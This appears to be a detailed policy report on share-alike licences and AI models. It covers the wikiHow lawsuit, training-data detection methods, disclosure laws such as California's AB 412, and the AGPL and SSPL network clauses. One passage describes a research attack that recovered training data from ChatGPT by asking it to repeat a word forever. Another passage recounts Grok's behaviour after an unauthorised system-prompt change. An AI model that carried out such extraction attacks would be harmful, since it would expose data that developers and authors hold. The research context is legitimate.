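The OpenStreetMap Foundation's guidelines on extracts and on address look-ups help only indirectly with machine learning. Under the guidelines, an extract of fewer than 100 map features is too small to trigger the licence, and people may store the coordinates they get by looking up addresses as long as they don't use them to rebuild a general-purpose map database. A developer could argue that a model's answers are like address look-ups because each uses a tiny part of the data, but contributors could reply that training used all of it. Neither guideline classifies a trained model as a produced work, an altered database or something else.

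### wikiHow, Wikimedia and ChatGPT

wikiHow, a site of how-to articles that volunteers and paid writers have built since 2005, sued OpenAI in New York on 21 August 2026. For most of its history it was a showcase for share-alike. Creative Commons' *wikiHow Reaches 50,000 Articles* (2009) reported that everything on the site carried a non-commercial share-alike licence. wikiHow stopped applying the licence to new text on 24 March 2025, but text from before that date remains under it.

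The lawsuit does not try to enforce that licence. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *wikiHow sues OpenAI for copyright infringement* (2026) lists four claims, none for breach of a licence: infringement through inputs, infringement in answers to users, responsibility for infringement by related parties, and removal of copyright information. IPWatchdog's *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT’s Use of Its How-To Library* (2026) describes the complaint at length without mentioning Creative Commons. wikiHow wants money and an order barring OpenAI from running any model trained on its works without permission, but it does not ask OpenAI to release a model.

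The facts in the complaint could have supported a share-alike claim. In late 2025, wikiHow prompted GPT-4 for text from its article on setting boundaries with a mother-in-law, and the model reproduced several sentences word for word. wikiHow also says that OpenAI's crawlers reached its site 148,529 times between May and July 2026, against its instructions. But an open model would do little for wikiHow's business. The company approached OpenAI about a paid licence in 2024, and objects that ChatGPT now produces substitutes for its pages.

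Copyright ownership may also have shaped the case. Volunteers keep the copyright in what they write for wikiHow and license it to the company. The suit covers 11,211 articles in which wikiHow has registered copyrights, about 2% of the more than 500,000 on the site. A volunteer who wrote one of the other articles could sue separately for breach of the share-alike terms, but would have to pay for the lawsuit alone.

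wikiHow's claim over copyright information matters to share-alike authors because a notice is how readers learn which licence applies. wikiHow says that OpenAI used extraction tools that kept the body of each article and discarded titles, bylines and terms-of-use notices. The programmers who sued GitHub raised a similar argument too late for the court to consider it. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court revived a case against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, as Patton (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. Those sites had also accused OpenAI of stripping copyright information from articles used in training, and a trial judge had dismissed their case in 2024 for lack of concrete harm. The revival should help wikiHow, which sued in the same federal district. The statute provides for $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so even a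 complete victory on this claim would bring in money without opening the model.

Wikimedia's position is worse for share-alike models. On 29 October 2026 it asked the judge hearing The New York Times's case against OpenAI for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), Wikimedia argues in the brief that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use. But it thinks retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages and builds an answer from them, is likely not fair use, so a chatbot that copies from Wikipedia would have to credit it and keep the material under the same licence.

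The judge had not accepted the brief when Rijo wrote on 2 November. Wikimedia says it worries that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web (Bonk, 2026, *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*). Wikipedia's editors own their text and can disagree, but the organisation best placed to argue for share-alike models has told a court that training probably needs no licence. On its view, share-alike would apply to some of a chatbot's answers, and an auditor would learn nothing from that about the weights or the training data.

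### CC signals

Creative Commons' proposal for AI, CC signals, uses short machine-readable statements instead of licenses. Every version includes a request for credit, and the steward of a collection can add a request for a contribution to the collection itself, a contribution to the wider commons, or an open AI system.

The open version is the one that matters for oversight. Its suggested ways to qualify include meeting the Open Source AI Definition or one of the two stricter classes of the Model Openness Framework. Those classes require training code as well as weights, so a developer that honoured the signal would release more than most open-weight developers do now.

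The signals rely mainly on norms, but they may have some legal force in the European Union. The draft format lets a steward refuse AI use except on stated terms, and a machine-readable refusal might count as a reservation of rights under the EU's commercial text-and-data-mining exception.

Many people who commented on the draft in 2025 thought it conceded too much. They wanted a way to refuse AI training outright, and saw little point in making polite requests to companies that had already copied their work. Creative Commons had aimed to release a first version that November. In December 2025 it helped add a "contribution" option to Really Simple Licensing, a standard that websites use to state their terms to crawlers. With that option, websites ask AI companies for money or in-kind help, but not to open their models.

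## Finding out that a model was trained on share-alike material

To enforce a share-alike condition, an author must first learn that a developer used the work. People who enforce the GPL can usually find this out from the product itself. An author can learn much less from a trained model, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

### GPL code in a device and text in a model

An engineer who suspects that a television contains BusyBox can download the firmware from the manufacturer's website, unpack it and run a standard utility that lists the readable text inside. BusyBox contains a banner with its name and version number, along with many error messages and help texts. Manufacturers often strip out function names, but the messages usually stay because the program has to print them. The engineer can then compile the same version and compare it with the file from the television.

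In 2011 Armijn Hemel and colleagues described software that automates much of this by comparing the text in a firmware file with a database of open-source programs. One match proves little, because programs borrow code from each other, but hundreds of matches with the same program are hard to explain unless the firmware contains it. The scan also identifies the program, and therefore its licence and the source code that the manufacturer must provide.

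Training a model destroys most of these clues. A developer typically reduces web pages to plain text, which can remove the licence notices, then deletes duplicates and splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words). Each batch of text changes the model's weights slightly, and the finished model contains billions of weights but no list of sources.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) notes that open-source projects find breaches through code scanning, manual review and community reports. It calls the tools for tracking adherence to model licences "severely lacking". It deals with clauses that forbid harmful uses, but people who release share-alike work have the same problem.

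### Four ways to show that a developer used a text

| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised text | The ability to query the model | The model retains the passage | In a test on GPT-2, 604 of 1,800 suspected passages were real training text |
| Membership inference | Usually the probabilities behind each word | The text was probably in the training set | Close to guessing in most tests on models of up to 12 billion weights |
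| Planted text | Control over the work before the developer copies it, and usually word probabilities | The developer trained on a copy of the marked version | Fair for long passages repeated 1,000 times, poor for shorter or rarer ones |
| Court-ordered disclosure | A lawsuit that survives early attempts to dismiss it | Which files the developer held and used | Depends on the developer's records |

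To extract memorised text, a tester can give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues with the original wording. Researchers often require a match of 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 words, to rule out coincidence. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues instead generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed 604 of them, partly with OpenAI's help. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data.

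These methods work much better for famous texts. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, on whole books. It had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. Most Wikipedia articles and GitHub projects are probably closer to Kadrey's novel than to Harry Potter, although popular code and widely copied text are easier to extract.

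A long match between a model's output and a text is good evidence that the model retains the words, and such evidence persuaded the Munich court in the case of song lyrics. It doesn't show which copy the developer used. A routine from a GPL program may have reached the training set through another project that wrongly labelled it as permissively licensed. Failure to extract a passage doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it, because the model may have learned from the text without memorising it, or the developer may filter the output. GitHub, for instance, lets Copilot users block suggestions that match public code.

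Membership inference relies on a weaker trace. A model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from its training set than to other text, so the tester combines the probabilities of the words in a text and compares the result with a threshold or with another model's result. Researchers often measure these tests by the chance that a training text scores higher than a text the model wasn't trained on, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Michael Duan and colleagues ran several of these tests in 2024 on models with known training data and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. Large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, which leaves little to detect.

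Some earlier results looked better than they should have because of how researchers chose the texts. If all the training texts are older than the comparison texts, a test can score well by recognising dates. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple methods could beat the published tests on eight datasets without using the model.

Even if a test scores well, an author trying to persuade a judge would have to show how often it wrongly flags models that were not trained on the author's text. Jie Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this would require a copy of the same model trained without that text, which only the developer could produce, at great expense. Testing a whole collection at once helps. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined many weak signals and correctly told apart the training and non-training portions of several datasets, with no false positives.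 But they needed comparison texts from the same source that the model had not been trained on. Wikipedia's editors would find these hard to supply, since nearly everything they write is immediately public.

Planted text makes it possible to calculate the risk of a false accusation. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 meaningless sentences of the same kind, picks one at random and puts it in the documentation of a GPL library. After a developer releases a model, the programmer ranks the sentences by the probability the model assigns to each, from highest to lowest. If the developer never used the library, the chosen sentence is equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of being in the top *r* of *N* sentences is *r*/*N*, so it would rank first of 1,000 by luck once in 1,000 times.

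This test has a known error rate but may fail to detect anything. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They could not reliably detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. Detection of longer sentences repeated 1,000 times scored 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. Few authors would want to repeat a nonsense sentence 1,000 times in their work, and a developer that deletes repeated passages would remove most of the copies. Share-alike terms also allow anyone to republish the work without the planted sentences.

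Catching a company copying doesn't guarantee a legal remedy. The lyrics website Genius alternated straight and curly apostrophes to spell "red handed" in Morse code, then found the pattern in Google's search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, so it sued for breach of its terms of use. A federal appeals court ruled against Genius in 2022 because copyright law overrode the contract claim.

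Court-ordered disclosure gives the best evidence. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, the record in Bartz showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and had not used every book in its library for training. Testing the model could not have established either fact. In The New York Times's case, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. The experts spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024 alone, and OpenAI engineers erased some of the results, apparently by accident.

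Courts usually restrict what the parties can do with confidential material, so an auditor outside the case may learn little from it. The committee's analysis also says that suing is the only way to find out whether a developer used a particular work, and that many artists cannot afford to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sees less of a problem, because courts have sometimes assumed facts against AI companies when the training data was unclear. Those assumptions help people who have already sued, but volunteers with no prospect of damages seldom sue.

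The evidence an author needs also depends on the licence. Under the GPL and the Creative Commons share-alike licence, duties begin when someone shares the work, so extraction is the most useful method because it can show that the released model contains the work. Membership tests, planted text and the developer's records would count for much more under a licence whose duty begins with training, such as the Contextual Copyleft AI licence.

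### What happens to licences as models are reused

Authors would have less need for such tests if licence information stayed with datasets and models as people reused them. To check how often this happens, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application all carried a permissive licence (MIT, Apache or BSD).

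Of the 1,015 datasets in these chains, 96.5% lacked the required licence text, as did 95.8% of the 4,077 models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications. Large organisations did no better, with both present in only 7 of their 462 items. Applications may do better largely because GitHub users usually add a licence file, while Hugging Face displays the licence as a label on an item's page.

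People also dropped copyright notices when they reused properly documented datasets and models. Model developers kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, and application developers kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104. The audit did not cover share-alike licences, but their notices are passed on through the same websites, and these licences require more than permissive ones do.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), did include share-alike. It covers licence information for 364,917 datasets, 1,627,519 models and 136,375 GitHub projects. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model in the same licence category. Licences conflicted in 17.5% of the 79,667 links between datasets and models that the researchers could assess. The most common conflict, 37.4% of the total, was a share-alike dataset with a permissively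 licensed model.

This figure shows how rarely people pass the licence on, but it doesn't measure copyright breaches. The researchers assumed that the dataset's terms carry over to the model, which is disputed under copyright law. Their share-alike category also included some software licences with weaker conditions, such as the Lesser GPL.

The study found conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications, but this headline figure is less informative about share-alike because 84.9% of the conflicts involved licences written specifically for AI models, many of which restrict how people use the model. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not cover these licences, only 3.2% of the links were in conflict. Share-alike models in permissively licensed applications accounted for 1,323 conflicts, about 1% of all those found.

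Some cases go unnoticed because licence records are missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence fields empty. The researchers trained software to predict the missing licences from each model's configuration file and tags. With the predictions included, changes from share-alike to a different licence rose from 14.0% to 18.7% of the incompatible licence patterns. These predictions may be good enough to decide which models to investigate, but they would hardly support a legal claim.

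The most serious gap is in training data. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that only 136,890 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (7.1%) named a training dataset in the field provided for it. Their results therefore come from the small share of models whose origins anyone can trace, and even among these, licences are rarely passed on.

### Laws on disclosing training data

Legislators have begun to require some disclosure, though seldom enough for an author to find a particular work.

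| Measure | Status | Detail required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training-content summary | In force for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Main datasets and most-used web domains, with general descriptions of other sources |
| California's AB 2013 | In force since 1 January 2026 | High-level summary of the datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material |
| California's AB 412 | Failed in August 2026 | An answer to each copyright owner who asks about their registered works |

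The AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under the template the European Commission published in July 2025, they have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. Developers of open-source models have to publish the summary as well. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

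A developer that scraped Wikipedia heavily would probably have to list its domain, which would help the editors. A programmer with a small GPL library would learn only that the developer had taken material from github.com. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, gives the example of a summary that mentions 11,000 books from a certain website. An author wouldn't know whether their own book was among them. Matulionyte also asks who will check that the summaries are complete.

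California's AB 2013 requires a summary of the training data for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must describe the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the developer bought or licensed them and whether they include copyrighted material. Almost any developer that trains on web pages would answer yes to the last question, so an author who uses a share-alike license could not learn from the answer whether their own work was included. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it.

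### The dispute over AB 412

The last version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) would have let copyright owners ask whether a developer's training data included particular works. An owner would send the developer proof of identity and the works' registration numbers. The developer would then have 30 days to search for exact or substantially similar copies and send back a list of what it found. If it didn't answer, the owner would have to give it another 30 days to comply before suing for $1,000 for each day of delay.

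An earlier version of the bill went further by requiring developers to document the copyrighted works they had trained on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) told the state senate in a letter of 1 June that this was effectively impossible. The US Copyright Office has no way to search its registrations automatically in bulk. One photograph on Flickr may be registered while the next is not, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. EFF argued that only large companies could afford to attempt compliance, so the bill would give them an advantage over small developers. It also argued that federal copyright law overrides a state law of this kind.

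Supporters replied that the technology already exists. The computer scientist Ben Zhao testified at a hearing on 8 June that storage companies routinely use software to find duplicate and near-duplicate files, and that the basic method dates from 1993 (transcribed on CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that ordinary good practice in data engineering would already produce a record of the training data (quoted in Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026).

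Zhao's reply doesn't fully answer EFF, because finding copies of a known work is much easier than discovering who owns every item in a dataset. But the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed at the same hearing to drop the duty to document everything. This met EFF's strongest objection, because the owner would identify the work and the developer would only have to look for it. There is also good evidence that such searches are practical at scale. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data, released a tool that compares a model's answers with trillions of tokens of that data within seconds.

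Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the senators that a test loose enough to recognise edited copies would also produce false matches. Matching code would be particularly difficult because thousands of unrelated projects contain the same standard routines. The final text required the developer to search the datasets and records it still "maintained", but not to keep them, so a company that had deleted its training data could have truthfully answered that it found nothing.

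The bill would also have done little for most share-alike authors. Apart from some old sound recordings, it covered only works that the owner had registered with the Copyright Office or that the office had indexed, and volunteers who write for Wikipedia or GitHub projects rarely register their work. It would, however, have rewarded openness by exempting models trained only on datasets that anyone could download for free.

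According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and the Senate's judiciary committee approved it by 12 to 0 in June 2026. It then went to the appropriations committee, which held it back on 13 August. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### The circularity problem

To enforce a share-alike duty, an author needs to know what a developer trained on. Outsiders can search published training data and use published weights to measure word probabilities, but they can do neither if a company offers only a filtered chatbot. A share-alike rule would therefore be easiest to enforce against developers who already disclose the most, although it is meant to open up those who keep their training data secret.

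A share-alike rule could also make developers disclose less. Matulionyte describes how Stability AI named the dataset behind its first image generators and then revealed less with each version, and suggests that lawsuits may explain the general decline in openness. If naming a GPL dataset could oblige a company to release its whole model, its lawyers would have a strong reason to advise against naming it. Developers who now name their datasets on Hugging Face would be the easiest to sue.

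Training is easier to prove for very large collections. OpenAI and Meta both listed Wikipedia among the sources for early models, and hardly anyone doubts that later ones used it. Wikipedia's editors could probably prove this without any of these tests, but they would still need evidence that the model retained their text. For a small library or a single photograph, even training is hard to prove.

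One solution is to put the burden of proof on the developer. French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 under which a court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if evidence made this plausible, unless the developer showed otherwise. A legislature could also require developers to keep their training data and let an independent body search it confidentially on behalf of authors. Developers would then no longer benefit from deleting their records.

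These measures would need a statute. A government that passed one would already have much of the training data information that a share-alike duty is supposed to produce, so the duty would matter mainly for getting the weights and training code.

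## Hosted services: the gap in the GPL and the Affero licence's answer

An author who proves that a model contains share-alike material may still have no claim under the GPL if the developer never gives anyone a copy. Routers and televisions come with their software inside, but most people use the leading AI models through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests), and the model stays on the developer's computers.

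The network-service loophole exists because the GPL requires people to supply source code only when they convey a program. The Free Software Foundation stated in version 3 that letting someone use a program over a network, without giving them a copy, does not count as conveying it.

If a company improves a GPL-licensed translation program and sells it on a disk, every buyer can demand the improved source code. If the company instead runs the program on a website and charges by the page, it doesn't have to give its customers that code. The GPL does cover code that a website sends to the visitor's browser, such as JavaScript, because the browser downloads a copy. With a chatbot, that includes the page with the text box but not the model.

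Hosted services were not a pertinent issue when the GPL's drafters wrote version 2 in 1991, according to Southern California Linux Expo's *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), a description of a conference talk. It also says the gap makes the GPL equivalent, for online applications, to a permissive licence like BSD. Kühn (2008), in *GPL, The 2-clause BSD of Network Services*, makes the same comparison but argues that most people comply with the GPL out of conviction and not merely from fear of a lawsuit. That may be true of programmers who share code with each other, but a company whose most valuable asset is a secret model has much less reason to release it voluntarily.

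### How the Affero clause arose

In January 2002 Richard Stallman, the lawyer Eben Moglen and Bradley Kühn met at MIT to discuss updating the GPL, with online services as a main topic. Henry Poole, whose company Affero ran an online service, also urged the Free Software Foundation to act. Kühn (2007) recalls in *stet and AGPLv3* that he thought of the solution a few days after the meeting. Version 2 of the GPL already stopped people from removing certain notices that a program displays. Kühn suggested a similar rule for source code, so that if a program offered users a copy of its own source, nobody could remove that feature.

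Affero (2002) published the first version of its licence in March of that year, with the new condition in section 2(d). Kühn and Moglen later disagreed about which of them had thought of the condition.

The Free Software Foundation then tried to include the idea in version 3 of the GPL. The second draft let developers add an Affero-type requirement to their own code. Many businesses that used free software opposed even this option, as did vendors and some developers. Other developers wanted the requirement to apply to everyone and disliked the wording, which protected particular ways of downloading the source. In *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, Smith (2007) gave the example of a programmer who adapts a program to communicate through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. DNS is not designed for delivering files, so the programmer might not be able to keep the download feature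 working.

The Free Software Foundation concluded that no new wording would satisfy both sides, and thought a compulsory clause "too drastic". It put the clause in a separate licence, the AGPL, and allowed people to combine AGPL code with code under version 3 of the GPL. The AGPL came out on 19 November 2007.

Smith saw an advantage in keeping the licences separate, because people who wanted to avoid the requirement could blacklist the AGPL. Some companies, including Google, have done so. Under this compromise, the AGPL's duty applies only if an author chooses the stricter licence and a company uses the code anyway.

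### What section 13 requires

Under section 13 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), anyone who modifies the program must make their version prominently offer its source code, free of charge, to all users who interact with it remotely over a network. Several phrases in the clause limit this duty. *Reading AGPL* (2021), a lawyer's guide for newcomers, explains the clause phrase by phrase.

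The first condition is "if you modify the Program", so a company that hosts an unmodified copy does not have to offer its users the source code. edA-qa mort-ora-y (2007), in *Free Software Foundation Releases GNU Affero General Public License version 3*, asked about this on a mailing list the day after the licence appeared. The gap usually does little harm with ordinary software, because users can get the source of an unmodified program from wherever the host got it. A company also cannot easily avoid the requirement by paying a contractor to make the changes, because the contractor's version would have to contain the offer of source code, and removing that offer would itself be a modification.

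The duty also depends on whether someone is "interacting" with the program, which is harder to determine when the program works behind another one. In a Debian mailing-list thread, *Re: Final text of AGPL v3* (2007), one participant was inclined to count only software that deals with the user directly. Another replied that this left web servers and network drivers unresolved. A person typing questions to a chatbot clearly interacts with the model. A job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to a model probably does not, and so could not demand its source, even though a rejected applicant may have more reason than the employer to want the model examined.

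Staff who use a modified program over their company's own network are arguably users too, since the clause covers "all users". But the company would at most have to offer the source code to its own employees, and the licence gives outsiders no right to it.

The AGPL also had a narrower aim than auditing. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes a developer who improves a free program and runs the improved version only on a private server, so the original author never gets the improvements. The AGPL fixes this by requiring the developer to offer the source to the server's users. The GNU Project acknowledges that this does not restore the control people lose when they do their computing on somebody else's server. A user who has the source can run a separate copy, but cannot inspect or change the one on the server.

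At a conference in 2026, Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped draft section 13, called the AGPL well-intended but doubted that it was well designed for its purpose, according to *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026). Fontana wants a freedom to verify, because a company can say its service runs a certain open-source program when it has altered the program.

Outsiders can check to some extent whether a host has changed a model. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin bought access to several of Meta's Llama models from commercial hosts and compared the answers with those from the weights Meta had published. In 11 of 31 cases the answers differed by more than chance would explain. The test cannot identify what a host changed, and outsiders cannot use it on a model whose weights are secret.

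### Truth Social and the recent AGPL disputes

The best-known use of section 13 involved Truth Social, a social network that Donald Trump's media company announced in October 2021. People quickly found a test version online. It looked like Mastodon, a free program for running social networks that is licensed under the AGPL, but the site's terms described its source code as the company's property. Software Freedom Conservancy said that early users had asked for the source and not received it, and that the company had 30 days to comply before it permanently lost its rights under the licence. Mastodon's developers sent a formal letter, and in November the company posted an archive of source code.

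Section 13 worked here within weeks and without a lawsuit. It helped that outsiders could recognise Mastodon from the screen, that the company needed the software to launch, and that it had little to lose by publishing the code. The archive showed how the site was built, but the AGPL gave nobody access to the company's moderation decisions or its data about users. Outsiders also could not confirm that the archive matched what was running on the company's servers.

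No court seems to have ruled on the network clause itself. The most prominent recent AGPL disputes have been about terms that owners add to the licence, and copies that people download.

Neo4j, a database company, used to offer its enterprise edition under the AGPL. In 2018 it added the Commons Clause, which forbids selling the software. John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, and others distributed a version without the clause. They relied on section 7 of the AGPL, which lets recipients remove any "further restriction". In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (2023), the Northern District of California described that right but concluded that Neo4j, as the original licensor, could add restrictions that recipients had to accept. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025), the court reasoned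 that section 10 bars licensees from adding restrictions but does not mention licensors.

The Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation (2025) filed briefs in the appeal, which ended in a voluntary dismissal. Kühn (2026), in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*, therefore says that no appeals court has heard the question. This slightly overstates the point, because in 2022, in an earlier appeal over false advertising, judges accepted Neo4j's reading of section 7 in an unpublished ruling that does not bind later courts.

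The same argument resurfaced in 2026. Nextcloud and IONOS, two companies that sell online services, announced Euro-Office, an office suite based on the code of ONLYOFFICE, whose developer uses the AGPL with extra terms. Those terms require distributors to keep the ONLYOFFICE logo but don't permit them to use the trademark. Sergey (2026), in *ONLYOFFICE flags license violations in “Euro-Office” project by Nextcloud and IONOS*, accused the partners of violating the licence and intellectual property law. Kühn replied that the two terms together form a trap, because a user may neither remove the logo nor display it. The Free Software Foundation also called the logo requirement inconsistent with the licence, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF to OnlyOffice*. On 21 April, ONLYOFFICE complained in *Open Letter to the Euro-Office Team* (Sergey, 2026) that the foundation had not answered a request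 for clarification sent two weeks earlier.

These disputes matter for share-alike models because a model's owner could release it under the AGPL with an added ban on publishing test results. An auditor could ignore the ban if recipients may remove such a term, but would have to obey it or risk a lawsuit if the Neo4j court was right.

A dispute over 3D printer software also concerns a hosted service. Bambu Lab's program for preparing designs, Bambu Studio, derives from a competitor's AGPL program and works with a closed networking library. Software Freedom Conservancy says in its *Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations* (2026) that Bambu must publish the library's source code because the library is part of the program. Bambu also pressed a developer, Paweł Jarczak, to withdraw a program that connected to its cloud service by another route. According to All3DP, Bambu argues that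 its terms of service, not open-source obligations, govern its cloud.

The Conservancy has started to reverse-engineer the library because it expects to get results sooner than it would in court. It can do this because every customer has a compiled copy. Even complete success would not give anyone the software on Bambu's servers. Similarly, an AI company could publish an AGPL app for talking to its chatbot without revealing anything about the model.

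### The Server Side Public License

In October 2018 MongoDB, another database company, replaced the AGPL with a stricter licence of its own, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). It complained that some cloud companies were testing the AGPL's limits. A cloud company could sell access to an unmodified MongoDB database and keep all its own software closed while complying with section 13 of the AGPL.

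The SSPL repeats most of the GPL, but its section 13 is very different. Anyone who offers the functions of the program, modified or not, to third parties as a service must publish the source code of the whole service under the SSPL and make it available to everyone, not only customers. This includes the software for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, so that someone else could run the same service.

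MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the SSPL, then withdrew the request in March 2019 after reviewers objected. In January 2021 the Initiative stated that the SSPL is not an open-source licence, since it discriminates against people who want to offer the program as a service. Compliance may also be impossible, because a cloud service typically runs on Linux, and a company that doesn't own Linux cannot put it under the SSPL. AI developers required to release their training data would have a similar problem if it contained other people's articles.

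No major cloud company is known to have published its service software because of the SSPL. In January 2019 Amazon launched a database service that accepts MongoDB's commands but does not use the SSPL code, so the licence did not require it to open its systems. Later that year Alibaba reached an agreement with MongoDB that let it sell the database as a service without opening its systems either.

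In January 2021 Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, replaced its permissive licence with the SSPL and a licence of its own. Amazon took the last permissive version and developed it as OpenSearch. Redis, a fast database that many websites use for temporary storage, made a similar change in March 2024. Within days the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a permissive continuation backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024 and Redis did the same in May 2025, but OpenSearch and Valkey continued.

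Hosting companies could do the same if a developer moved a permissively licensed model to a share-alike licence, because they could keep serving the last permissive version. But database software from 2021 is still useful today, while a model from that year is obsolete. A fork of a model would lose most of its value within a year unless someone paid to go on training it, so a stricter licence on each new release might have more effect than stricter licences had on databases.

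### What would count as modifying a model

The AGPL defines modifying a work as copying from it or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission, other than by making an exact copy. The licence can therefore bind people who modify a model's weights only if copyright protects the weights. That is doubtful in the United States, because American law requires a human author and a training program produces the weights.

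Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO models for finding objects in images, has licensed its software under the AGPL since 2023, when it switched from the GPL. The company maintains that models people train with its software also fall under the AGPL, and it sells an enterprise licence to customers who want to keep their models closed.

Suppose a salmon farm uses Ultralytics' software to train a model that counts fish in underwater video, then sells the counting service to other farms. If the farm fine-tuned weights that Ultralytics had published, that looks like a modification of the weights, provided that copyright protects them. If it trained the model from random starting weights, Ultralytics' claim is much weaker. Under section 2 of the AGPL, the licence covers a program's output only if the output's content amounts to a covered work, and the trained weights are output that doesn't contain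 the training program's code. The farm would also run Ultralytics' software on its server, but section 13 would not apply to that software unless the farm had modified it.

Developers can also fine-tune a model without changing its weights, by training a small separate file, called an adapter, that adjusts the model's calculations as it runs. A company that does this might argue that it is hosting an unmodified model. That argument would be hard to defend, because an adapter works only with the model it was made for and many hosts merge the two before use. But the licence does not mention adapters, and a company with good lawyers could prolong the dispute for years.

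Writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message, does not modify the model. The model processes the prompt as input, just as it does the user's question, and its weights do not change. However, editing a prompt file that comes with the model as part of the licensed work probably would modify the work. A company could therefore trigger section 13 by changing one sentence in the supplied file, but avoid it by storing a much longer prompt elsewhere.

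This omission is serious for oversight because prompts can greatly change a model's behaviour. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. It did so because of public embarrassment, and the AGPL would not have required it to, even if Grok had been an AGPL model.

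The AGPL's source-code duty extends to surrounding software that the modified program is specifically designed to require. It would not normally cover a separate program that blocks certain answers, a billing system or the documents that a chatbot searches. If a programmer built the filter into an AGPL program that runs the model, section 13 would cover it. The SSPL would cover nearly all the software in both cases. This would give an auditor a much better picture of the service, but publishing the filters would also help people who want to get past them.

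The AGPL does not bind a program's owner either, so Ultralytics can offer its own models online without releasing anything, and it can sell exemptions to others. Fontana points out that this practice, called dual licensing, is a common business use of the AGPL. A surveillance company that pays for an enterprise licence does not have to publish anything, while a university group that cannot afford one does.

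### One fine-tuned model under four kinds of duty

Suppose a company that makes software for veterinary clinics downloads a share-alike language model and fine-tunes it on 40,000 clinic notes so that it can draft instructions for pet owners. The table assumes that a court would accept the disputed claims that copyright protects the weights and that fine-tuning modifies them. The hypothetical statute requires anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model to publish the weights, the training code and a description of the data.

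| What the company does | GPL-type licence | AGPL-type licence | Server Side-type licence | Share-alike statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Publishes the fine-tuned model | Weights and other source material, to whoever receives the model | The same, and the model must come with an offer of source to remote users | The same as the GPL type | Weights, training code and a description of the data, to everyone |
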